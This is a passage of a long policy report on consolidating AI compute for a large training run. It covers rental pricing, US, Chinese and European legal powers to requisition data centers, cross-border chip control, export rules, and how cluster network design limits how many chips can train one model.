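Labs rent more compute before they ration what they have because taking compute from customers would lose them more money. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If half of that spending went to serving customers, each dollar of it brought in about $3.60. On average, Anthropic could therefore pay more than three times its usual price to rent extra chips and still lose less than by taking them from its customers.

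By contrast, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year. With half of that compute used for inference, it earned $1.60 of revenue per dollar of inference compute. Moving half of its inference chips for 100 days would have cost about $1.8 billion in lost revenue, at the year's average rate, and disrupted a service with around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. A lab with many free users can free up chips with little loss of revenue if it is willing to anger those users.

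### How a large buyer raises its own price

Renting looks affordable by comparison, although the price would rise above $3 an hour. At $3, a million H100e would cost $7.2 billion for 100 days, and Mowshowitz's summary of the filing puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion.

In the short run the number of installed chips is fixed, so a buyer can get more only by outbidding current users. Those who value their chips least give them up first, so each further block has to come from someone who values it more. Sellers who notice the buying also raise the price for everyone.

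Suppose a firm rents 500,000 H100e at $2.00 an hour and wants 500,000 more, and its bidding pushes the market price up to $2.60. If it has to pay the new price on everything, its hourly bill rises from $1 million to $2.6 million. Each extra chip effectively costs it $3.20 an hour, rather than $2.60, because adding them also raised the price of the ones it already rented. Long-term contracts partly protect a firm by fixing the price of its existing chips until renewal. The higher price then applies to the firm's new chips and to other customers who rent by the hour or whose contracts are about to expire.

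By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. Anthropic's compute spending was reportedly doubling, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Its amended filing also shows $5.0 billion in one quarter for short-term compute, a more expensive option it uses when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

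This evidence only suggests how one buyer would affect the market, because other companies were bidding as well, including those that run openly available models, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the two labs. But prices rose even though the world's stock of chips was growing fast, which should have held them down. A firm that tried to rent a million H100e within a few weeks would be asking for about a ninth of the roughly 9 million commercially available at the end of 2025, with almost no new supply arriving in time. It should expect to pay well over 30% extra, and the last owners to agree could charge the most, especially if their chips sat next to ones the buyer had already rented.

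## Legal powers of the United States to take over data centers and chips

A government can do something that no bidder can: it can make a cloud company serve it ahead of other paying customers. In the United States, "seizing compute" could mean any of four acts, and the law treats them differently:

1. Jumping the queue. A *rated order* is a government order that a supplier must by law fill before its other business. The company still owns and runs the chips.
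2. Allocating capacity. The government tells an owner how to divide its chips among users, who may include private firms.
3. Taking temporary possession. Officials, or managers they appoint, run the data center for a time and then give it back.
4. Taking title. The government becomes the owner.

A rated order could be enough for a 100-day training run, because the government would need to use the chips but not own them. It is also the step the president has the clearest authority to take.

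### What the Defense Production Act permits

The main law is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The first section of Title I lets the president give priority to any contract he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and make any capable supplier accept it. The government could therefore order a lab to provide training as a service, but the lab's engineers would be free to resign because the section excludes employment contracts.

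Federal agencies routinely issue rated orders. They issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or nearly a thousand a day, according to a government audit cited in the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* sets two levels of priority, called DO and DX. DO orders rank equally with one another and ahead of unrated business, and DX orders rank ahead of DO orders. Agencies already use the system to buy software and IT services (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*), so an order for ordinary cloud computing would not be new.

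Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may refuse a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse to supply something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. That exception probably covers the chips Meta uses to choose advertisements. A company that has sold part of its capacity must accept rated orders up to the amount or share it sold, so Google, which sells some of its capacity, would find it harder to refuse.

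Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate. A data center is a facility, and renting out its chips is a service. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used it since, apart from allocating some medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. The Commerce Department's rules allow allocation only where rated orders would not be enough or would badly disrupt supply.

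The president has to make two further findings before using Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market": that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on all uses of Title I. The statute's wording is narrower, and agencies could hardly issue a thousand rated orders a day if each needed a presidential finding. A plan to ration AI chips nationwide would need both findings, though an order to one cloud company probably would not. In the shortage of 2026, a president could make the case for both without much trouble.

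Title I doesn't clearly allow officials to take over a data center. Title II of the original act let the president requisition property, or just its use, when the need was immediate and he had exhausted other means. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, when it renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A government lawyer could still argue that "allocate facilities" in Title I is broad enough to cover temporary possession. But then Congress would have had little reason to write Title II, and a court would probably notice that Congress later let it expire.

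Two powers in Title VII of the Defense Production Act could help the government prepare for consolidation. The first lets it demand information from industry. In 2023, the Biden administration issued an order that used this power to make AI companies report their training runs and large computing clusters. President Trump later rescinded the order, but a similar one could produce a register of chips, which nobody now keeps. The second power lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, which give participants a defense against antitrust claims. Five cloud companies willing to pool their chips could do so under such an agreement.

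### How long the act lasts

Most of the DPA is temporary. Title I lapsed in October and November 2025 and was due to lapse again on September 30, 2026, until Congress extended it to December 11 in a stopgap spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 370 to 48 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and the president signed it on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

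As of December 5, Congress had not extended the DPA again. According to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), Senate leaders were preparing a year-end package that would combine another stopgap funding bill with the annual defense bill. Either bill could include a DPA extension. Another short renewal seems likely, since Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times.

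A lapse in the act would not stop a run that had already begun. Haynes Boone explains that companies must still carry out rated contracts signed before the expiry date, and that the act's protection against lawsuits is permanent. A 100-day order placed on December 10 could run until March 20, 2027, even if the act expired the next day. Agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new orders under an umbrella contract that already has a rating. If the project needed a rated order for extra switches or generators, it might have to wait for Congress to renew the act.

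A longer renewal could come with new limits. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the act to September 2031 and allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would also cap control of civilian distribution at one year, with a possible 180-day extension. It would cut "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate" and raise the maximum fine for disobeying from $10,000 to $100,000.

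These limits would do little to prevent a training run. A president can declare a national emergency with a signature, and a 100-day run would finish well within a year. The change from "necessary or appropriate" to "necessary" might matter more, because a company could argue that the government did not need its chips when others were available to rent. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

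### The threats against Anthropic and Nvidia

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted Claude available for any lawful use. The episode led lawyers to examine closely how far Title I of the DPA applies to AI, although the dispute was not about chips.

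Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon could make of Anthropic. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could say that it was buying an existing product on different terms, and rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks fit. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Neither argument is certain to succeed, though Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language favors the government. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that would look much more like a new product. Some federal agencies hold that they can make a company accept orders for things it doesn't normally supply. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and the Supreme Court has recently been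 unwilling to find sweeping powers in vague statutes.

An order for plain computing time would be easier to defend legally than either demand, because the government would be asking for a product the cloud company already sells, on existing terms. An order that also required a rebuilt network, or a cluster the company has never offered as a single machine, would be harder to defend because it comes closer to demanding a new product. A large training run is most likely to need these additions.

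In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The law gives no clear way to install a chief executive. An administration official suggested that the government could instead use it to push more of Nvidia's production toward military projects, which would hurt profits. *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the act doesn't support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would work better as pressure.

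The government threatened to use the act in both cases, if the *Post* was right about the second, and neither case produced a court ruling on AI. A threat can be enough, because a cloud company facing a possible rated order might prefer to negotiate a lease that lets it choose which chips to give up.

### Other statutes that allow seizure

With Title II gone, an administration that wanted physical possession would have to look elsewhere. Four older powers come closest:

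| Law | Emergency required | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Selective service law (50 U.S.C. 3816) | None beyond a finding that prompt delivery serves national security | Take possession of a plant, mine or other facility whose operator doesn't fill an order |
| Industrial mobilization (Title 10) | War, or imminent war | Take possession of a plant that makes, or could readily make, military supplies, if its operator refuses an order |
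| Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) | For wire facilities, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any proclaimed national emergency | Use, control or close communications facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1701–1702) | A declared emergency over a threat mainly or partly from abroad | Control property in which a foreigner has an interest; take title only from those involved in an attack or armed hostilities |

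The selective service law applies even without a war, but it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission (U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, 2019). Chip time is neither an article nor a material, so the government could try ordering a finished model for the military instead. A data center might then count as an "other facility" capable of producing it, if Congress had specifically authorized the purchase. The government can take possession only after the operator "refuses or fails" to give the order precedence, so it couldn't use this law to seize a data center from a company that cooperates. For orders above $25 million, the president must also notify Congress and wait 60 days of continuous session, according to PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*. A large training run would pass $25 million in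 its first day, and the wait would use up most of the time that consolidation is supposed to save.

The same law has a special clause for steel producers but none for computing. The steel clause lets the government take immediate possession of a plant, and refusal is punishable by up to three years in prison.

Title 10 avoids the 60-day wait but requires war or imminent war. Under its *Industrial mobilization* section, the president may order "necessary products or materials" from any industry able to make them. If a company refuses, he may seize a plant that is equipped for manufacturing or readily convertible to it. Nvidia calls data centers "AI factories", and a government lawyer would surely cite the term to argue that they qualify. But the provision dates from 1916 and concerns arms, ammunition and supplies for troops. A court might well refuse to treat training a model as manufacturing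 in peacetime, but it would probably be reluctant to block a seizure on that ground during a war with a major power.

The Communications Act applies more clearly to the cables between data centers than to the chips inside them. It defines wire communication to include the equipment and services incidental to transmitting messages. That covers the fiber between data centers and perhaps the switches at each end, but a chip calculating gradients isn't transmitting messages. The Act's emergency power over radio also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as every computer does, but only if they could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. In wartime, the Act could help a project connect its sites once it had obtained the chips some other way.

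Under the emergency economic powers law, the president may "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreign national has any interest, and a foreign customer's lease on American chips could be such an interest. Presidents have used the law to freeze property and block deals rather than to put assets to use. Here it would be most useful for voiding foreign companies' leases, so that cloud companies could rent the chips to someone else. The law doesn't cover chips that an American company owns and uses itself, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

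None of these laws gives the president a general power to take title to a working American data center. The government can condemn real estate where a statute authorizes it, but racks of chips are mostly personal property. Permanent nationalization would need a new act of Congress, which wouldn't necessarily be slow, as the eleven weeks in 1950 show. Congress could pass a requisition law even faster if it were frightened enough.

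### What the Constitution adds

On April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills without relying on a statute. The steel companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black's opinion held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither, even with troops fighting in Korea. Two statutes did allow seizures at the time, the selective service law and Title II of the DPA, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions of either. It had considered the Title II procedure too slow.

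Lawyers today rely mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president goes against Congress's will. A rated order for computing time falls in the strongest category because Title I expressly authorizes it. Seizing a data center without a statute would probably fall in the weakest, since Congress has allowed seizure only under listed conditions and has let the broadest seizure power expire. The government could answer that an expired law isn't a prohibition, and that Congress wasn't thinking about AI in 1953. But Truman's case for seizing the steel mills was also weak, even though the country was at war.

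Courts may take weeks to stop an unlawful seizure. A district judge ruled against the steel seizure after three weeks, but higher courts suspended the order, and the government held the mills for 55 days in all. On a similar schedule, a training run that started on the day of the seizure could be more than half finished when the Supreme Court stopped it. The government could keep the partly trained model unless a judge ordered otherwise.

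The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but it doesn't usually stop the taking. Owners sue for the money afterwards, which can take years. The Army took over an Omaha laundry in 1942 and kept it until 1946. The company had no other plant, so it lost its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that fair rent for the building and machines was not enough, and that the company could also claim for any loss in the value of its customer routes. When the government takes a business permanently, it normally owes nothing for lost customers because the owner can set up again elsewhere, but an owner who will get the laundry back in a year or two can't sensibly do that.

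A cloud company could rely on *Kimball* if the government took its whole fleet of chips. A company that kept a good part of its chips would have a weaker claim, because it could go on serving its best customers. Two other wartime cases bear on how much rent the government would owe. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had taken part of a warehouse for a year, and the Court held that it owed the market rate for a short let, not the lower rate in the company's 20-year lease. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat, the Court held that an owner can't claim the part of a price rise caused by the government's own need. Together, the cases suggest that a cloud company could claim the short-term rental price of chips from before the government entered the market, but not the price afterwards.

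### A worked case: 60% of a cloud company's chips for 100 days

Suppose a cloud company has a million H100e in the United States. It rents 200,000 to on-demand and interruptible customers and 500,000 under reserved contracts, and runs its own services on the other 300,000. The Pentagon wants 600,000 for 100 days. If they could all work on one training run, which is a large assumption, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or five times the compute used to train Grok 3.

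The quickest lawful way is a rated order for the company's standard service. The company would have ten working days to accept or reject a DX order, compared with 15 for a DO order, and a DX rating would also put the run ahead of the Pentagon's other cloud contracts. The order is for fewer than the 700,000 chips the company already rents out, so the company can't refuse by saying it needs the chips for its own use. If it willfully disobeyed, the maximum fine would be $10,000, equal to about 20 seconds of rent, but its executives would risk up to a year in prison and the government could seek an injunction. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which the judge can do within days.

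The company would probably clear the on-demand and interruptible customers first, within hours or days. The remaining 400,000 H100e would have to come from reserved customers or its own services. Reserved customers couldn't win damages from the company, because the DPA protects anyone who breaks a contract to obey a rated order. It is less clear whether they could get money from the government, since two cases over First World War requisitions had opposite outcomes. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a contract for cheap steel plate when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. The buyer got nothing, because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government requisitioned a power company's entire output at Niagara Falls, and a paper mill lost the water it had a right to draw from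 the company's canal. The mill won, because its right to the water was property. A lab leasing specific racks in a specific building would argue that its position resembled the paper mill's. A customer who had reserved a number of chip-hours from a general pool would be in a position closer to Omnia's.

The rules forbid a supplier to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, so any dispute over the rent would be about which orders are comparable. The order covers 600,000 H100e for 2,400 hours, or 1.44 billion H100e-hours. That would cost **$4.3 billion** at $3 an hour, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in its flexible lease, or $2.8 billion at the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Title I provides no money for the purchase, so the Pentagon would need an appropriation to cover it.

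The company would also lose some customers for good. If a tenth of the reserved business it displaced stayed away for a year, it would lose about $1.05 billion in sales (40,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 per chip-hour). The company would probably have to bear this loss because it had received its regular price under a contract, whereas *Kimball* concerned a business that the government had occupied.

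The more useful the order is for training, the harder it is to defend. Chips scattered over a dozen regions would satisfy a contract for 600,000 H100e, but the project would want particular buildings, the newest chips, and whole network halls with no other customers in them. If the company offers large customers dedicated clusters on those terms, the government can order the same. If it doesn't, the company may refuse unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could then use its allocation power to tell the company which customers to move out of which halls. Moving customers fits the word "allocate" better than retraining a model does, but no court has ruled on this use of the power for a data center.

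The same order would face more legal obstacles if it went to all five of the largest American owners. It would take sixty percent of their operating chips, or nearly 7 million H100e, some of them abroad, and most of the country's AI services would have to shrink at once. The government would be controlling the general distribution of AI chips in any ordinary sense of the phrase, so the president would need to make the two findings. Google and Meta could also object that they keep much of their capacity for their own use. The order would be the largest peacetime diversion of private industry in American history, and a judge would probably want clearer authorization from Congress than a sentence written for copper and aluminum.

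## Legal powers in China, Europe and elsewhere, and chips held abroad

Chinese law gives the government clearer authority to take over data centers than American law does. The revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on October 1, 2026 (人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026)).

### What China's mobilization law allows

The law applies when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. "Development interests" is a new addition, and the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026) takes it to include overseas interests and technology supply chains. Beijing could therefore argue that losing access to foreign chips justified mobilization, even without a war.

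Normally the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on a full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires immediate action, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act while reporting to the Standing Committee. Xi Jinping is president and heads both the Communist Party and the military commission, so a decision could take effect within a day.

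Governments at county level and above may then take civilian resources if stockpiles can't meet the need in time, as CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* explains. The April draft, National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defined these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use. That easily covers a data center, including chips that a lab only rents. Under the draft:

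1. the military unit that needs the resource submits a request
2. the local government registers what it takes and gives the owner a receipt
3. the government can have the resource modified to meet military requirements
4. after use, the government restores it to its original function and returns it.

The third step would be valuable for a training run because a Chinese company would have to let engineers rewire its data halls, whereas an American cloud company might refuse an order for a cluster it has never offered as a single machine. The exemptions cover little more than household necessities and the property of care institutions. The final law also added expropriation, which transfers ownership permanently.

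A milder power, similar to an American rated order, requires companies that supply equipment, energy, technology, data or software for military research and production to serve that work first during mobilization. Hoffman notes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the 2010 version of this duty did not include data or software.

The draft doesn't mention computing power by name, but Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law, told a military newspaper that the revision extends mobilization to the dispatch of computing power (佟 (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*). This is one scholar's reading, though it fits the broad definition of civilian resources.

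The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) entitles owners to "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses. The draft sets no formula for the amount and no deadline for payment. If "direct" excludes the loss of customers who never come back, a Chinese cloud company would have a weaker claim than the Omaha laundry had in *Kimball*.

China may also have a better list of what it could take. The law makes surveys of "mobilization potential" part of official statistics and requires companies to answer them truthfully. Before the law's revision, Richter and Rosen described information systems for tracking such resources in *China National Defense Mobilization System*. It isn't public whether these systems include AI chips, but the government could add them just by changing the questionnaire.

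### Influence without a mobilization order

The Chinese state can move some chips without using the mobilization law. It owns the three big telecom carriers, which run large computing centers, and it appoints their executives. Private technology companies have Party committees, and state funds hold small stakes with board rights in some of their subsidiaries. Regulators also give companies unpublished instructions. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. That shows the government can closely control what companies buy, but giving up chips that already serve customers would hurt them much more, so they would have more reason to stall.

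The government is also linking computing centers across the country. Its "East Data, West Computing" program, begun in 2022, set up eight national hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. In 2025 the industry ministry set a goal of connecting the country's public computing capacity under common standards by 2028. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) connects this work with growing demand, which passed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over a thousand times the level two years earlier.

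These networks mainly help customers find and rent spare capacity at other centers. In an emergency, they would give the government common software and show it which capacity was idle, so it could quickly send separate jobs to separate centers, but they don't make distant centers work as one machine.

The mobilization law could cover almost every AI chip in China, including those of foreign companies. Those chips total about 1.6 million H100e by the sales count, or under 600,000 by ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate. The computing networks include fewer chips, but nobody has published the number. Some sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

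### Britain, the European Union and France

European governments have emergency powers too, but they differ in whether they cover computing and whether a company can say no.

| Law | Trigger | Duration | Does it cover computing? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency threatening serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism threatening national security | 30 days, renewable | Yes, as property | Approval by both Houses of Parliament; proportionality; human rights law |
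| EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | A crisis that severely disrupts the single market, declared by the member states in the Council | Six months, extendable | No, priority requests are for goods | Companies may decline |
| France: Defense Code, as amended in 2023 | A present or foreseeable threat to the population, the territory or activities essential to the nation | As long as necessary | Yes, as goods or services | Cabinet decree; proportionality; compensation |

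The British act lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The need must be urgent and existing law inadequate, and falling behind in AI would hardly qualify as an emergency. The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them. A 100-day run would need four sets of regulations in a row, and Parliament could end the run by rejecting any of them. During the Covid pandemic the government passed a new statute instead, which took Parliament less than a week. The government would probably do the same if it wanted the country's AI chips.

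The EU itself has no general power to seize a data center. In a declared emergency, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods. A company that declines must explain why, and it is bound only if it accepts. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 provides for compulsory priority orders to semiconductor factories. These could bring forward the delivery of new chips but couldn't redirect installed ones.

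France has the most suitable power. Its cabinet can requisition any person, goods or services needed to meet the threat, so it could take over the building, the chips and the engineers' work with a single decree. It must end the measure as soon as the need has passed. Compensation covers direct material loss, and French requisition law has traditionally excluded the profit an owner could have made.

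None of this would make a very large training run possible. If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, all other countries together have about 18%, or 2.9 million H100e. No European country has more than a fraction of that.

### When the owner, the chips and the customer are in different countries

Suppose an American company owns a data center in Malaysia with 100,000 H100e and rents all of it to a Chinese lab. Each of the three governments can compel someone different:

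- **Malaysia** can compel the people on site. Its police can enter the building, its courts can give orders to the local staff, and it can have the power cut.
- **The United States** can give orders to the parent company, whose engineers can probably control the machines from headquarters. They could end the lab's access, start another job or lock out the local staff.
- **China** can order the lab to use its rented hours for a state project. That works only while the American company lets the lab log in.

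All three could stop a training run more easily than they could take it over. If Malaysia seized the building, the passwords, encryption keys and management software might be in America. Local engineers could eventually wipe and restart servers with Nvidia chips, which many companies know how to run. Google's TPUs would be far less useful without Google's help. The American company could run a job for the Pentagon only as long as Malaysia did not cut the power.

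American law is clearer about data abroad than about chips abroad. The 2018 CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The Defense Production Act has no similar clause for computing capacity. The government could order computing time from an American parent company and let that company choose the site, but it can't enforce a rated order against a foreign company. The Pentagon instead has agreements with more than a dozen allies that let each side request priority deliveries from the other's industry. Most of these agreements depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. An ally would also have more reason to resist losing chips than sharing data, because its own services can keep running when data is copied.

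The dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner, shows how a seizure can go wrong when a company spans two countries. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, fearing that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. The order relied on the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used in this way. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short, and the minister suspended the order on November 19. The Dutch government could control Nexperia's headquarters but not the Chinese plant that the chip supply depended on.

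### Remote-access controls

Export controls give the United States another way to influence data centers abroad. A rule in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The Commerce Department says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export controls through data centers in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

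The rule works through the supply of chips. An operator in Malaysia that keeps a large Chinese customer may need a license for its next shipment, and breaching the rule could bring penalties and cut the operator off from American technology. License requirements normally apply when someone exports or transfers an item, so the rule may have less force against an operator whose chips are already in place. But most operators need to keep buying because their current chips will soon be out of date, so most would probably drop the customer.

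Dropping the customer makes the chips available to other renters but doesn't give them to the US government. An American lab or agency would still have to pay to rent them. In a shortage that could be valuable, since the chips would already be installed and powered. A Chinese lab in the middle of a training run would have to move the run to other chips or stop it.

The same rule makes American companies more likely to own the chips in such places. It adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters, subject to reporting. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also limits sales to China. One condition for a license is that the seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau are no more than half of its shipments to American customers.

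### The largest share one state could direct

The United States could direct more chips than any other state. About 72% of the world's AI compute is on its territory, but companies can probably refuse rated orders for capacity they keep for themselves. Meta, which has no cloud business, owned about 11.5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the half of Google's compute that doesn't go to its cloud business was another 12.5%. If 72% of this Meta and Google compute is in the United States, excluding it removes 17% of the world total and leaves **about 55%**, or 8.8 million H100e. That is somewhat too high, because other companies also keep chips for their own use.

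An order on that scale might fail in court, but Congress could raise the share to the full 72% with a new requisition law. American companies own many of the chips in other countries, but the US government could use those only with the host countries' consent. Even if every country except China agreed, the total would be about 90%.

China's legal power is broader, but it would apply to only about 10% of the world's compute, or less than 4% if ChinaTalk's estimate is right. Chinese companies could add chips they rent abroad, as long as the owners and the US government allowed it.

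## How many chips one site's network can join

A firm or government that gains control of a data center gets its wiring along with its chips. The wiring largely determines how many of those chips can train the same model, because the chips have to exchange data at every update.

### The layers of a training cluster

Each chip keeps its part of the model in fast memory on its own package. A *scale-up domain* is a small set of chips, such as those in one rack, joined by the fastest links. The *scale-out network* joins many of these domains through switches, which pass data from one port to another. A separate, slower network usually carries training data and saved copies of the model to and from storage.

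The table compares a cluster of Nvidia Blackwells, described in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), with a cluster of Google's newest training chips. The Google figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) and ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Nvidia's advertised scale-up speed adds both directions together, and Google's presumably does too, so the table halves both.

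| Layer | Nvidia Blackwell | Google TPU 8t | What it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chip | about 190 GB at 8,000 GB/s | 216 GB at 6,500 GB/s | The chip's own part of the model |
| Scale-up domain | 72 chips, 900 GB/s each | up to 9,600 chips, 1,200 GB/s each | Layers split across chips; experts |
| Scale-out network | 100 GB/s per chip | 50 GB/s per chip | Groups of layers on different chips; gradients |

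The last column follows from how well each kind of traffic can overlap with computation. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's practice. When engineers split a single layer across chips, the chips often sit idle until the results arrive, so this traffic stays on the fastest links. Traffic from splitting a model by expert or by groups of layers partly overlaps with computation. Data parallelism moves the most data, but most of the exchange can happen while the chips are computing, so it can use the slowest links.

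Delay also grows with distance. In Meta's network, compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of a building, and 30 times as long between buildings. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports measured delays of 5.1 microseconds between two machines on the same switch and 6.5 microseconds through a second tier of switches.

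Links to storage are slower still. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) connects each server to storage at about 25 GB/s, over a separate network so that saving the model doesn't delay the exchange of gradients.

The trillion-parameter example from the introduction shows how much scale-out bandwidth a run needs. Each copy of the model occupies 100 H100s and handles 16,000 tokens per update. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each update takes a copy roughly 10¹⁷ operations, or 2.4 seconds at 40% utilization. Each chip holds 20 GB of the two-terabyte gradient and sends about twice that in an efficient all-reduce. An H100's usual 50 GB/s network card sends 40 GB in 0.8 seconds. Most of that can overlap with the computation, so the network slows the run only slightly. At a quarter of the bandwidth, sending would take 3.2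 seconds, and the chips would be idle for part of every update.

### How switch size limits the network

A network has *full bandwidth* if every chip in one half can send data to the other half at full speed at the same time. A single switch with *k* ports can connect *k* chips at full bandwidth. Engineers arrange switches in tiers to connect more.

With two tiers, each lower switch uses half of its ports for chips and the other half for links to upper switches. Each upper switch uses all *k* of its ports to reach *k* different lower switches:

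*k* lower switches × *k*/2 chips each = **k²/2 chips**

With three tiers, the middle switches also have to keep half of their ports for links upward. A group can then have only *k*/2 lower switches, or *k*²/4 chips, and each top switch reaches *k* groups:

*k* groups × *k*²/4 chips each = **k³/4 chips**

A Blackwell's network card runs at 800 gigabits a second (100 GB/s), so a switch that handles 51.2 terabits a second has 64 ports at that speed. Two tiers of these switches join 2,048 chips, and three tiers join 65,536. The smaller network needs 96 switches and the larger one 5,120, so the third tier raises the number of switches per chip by two thirds.

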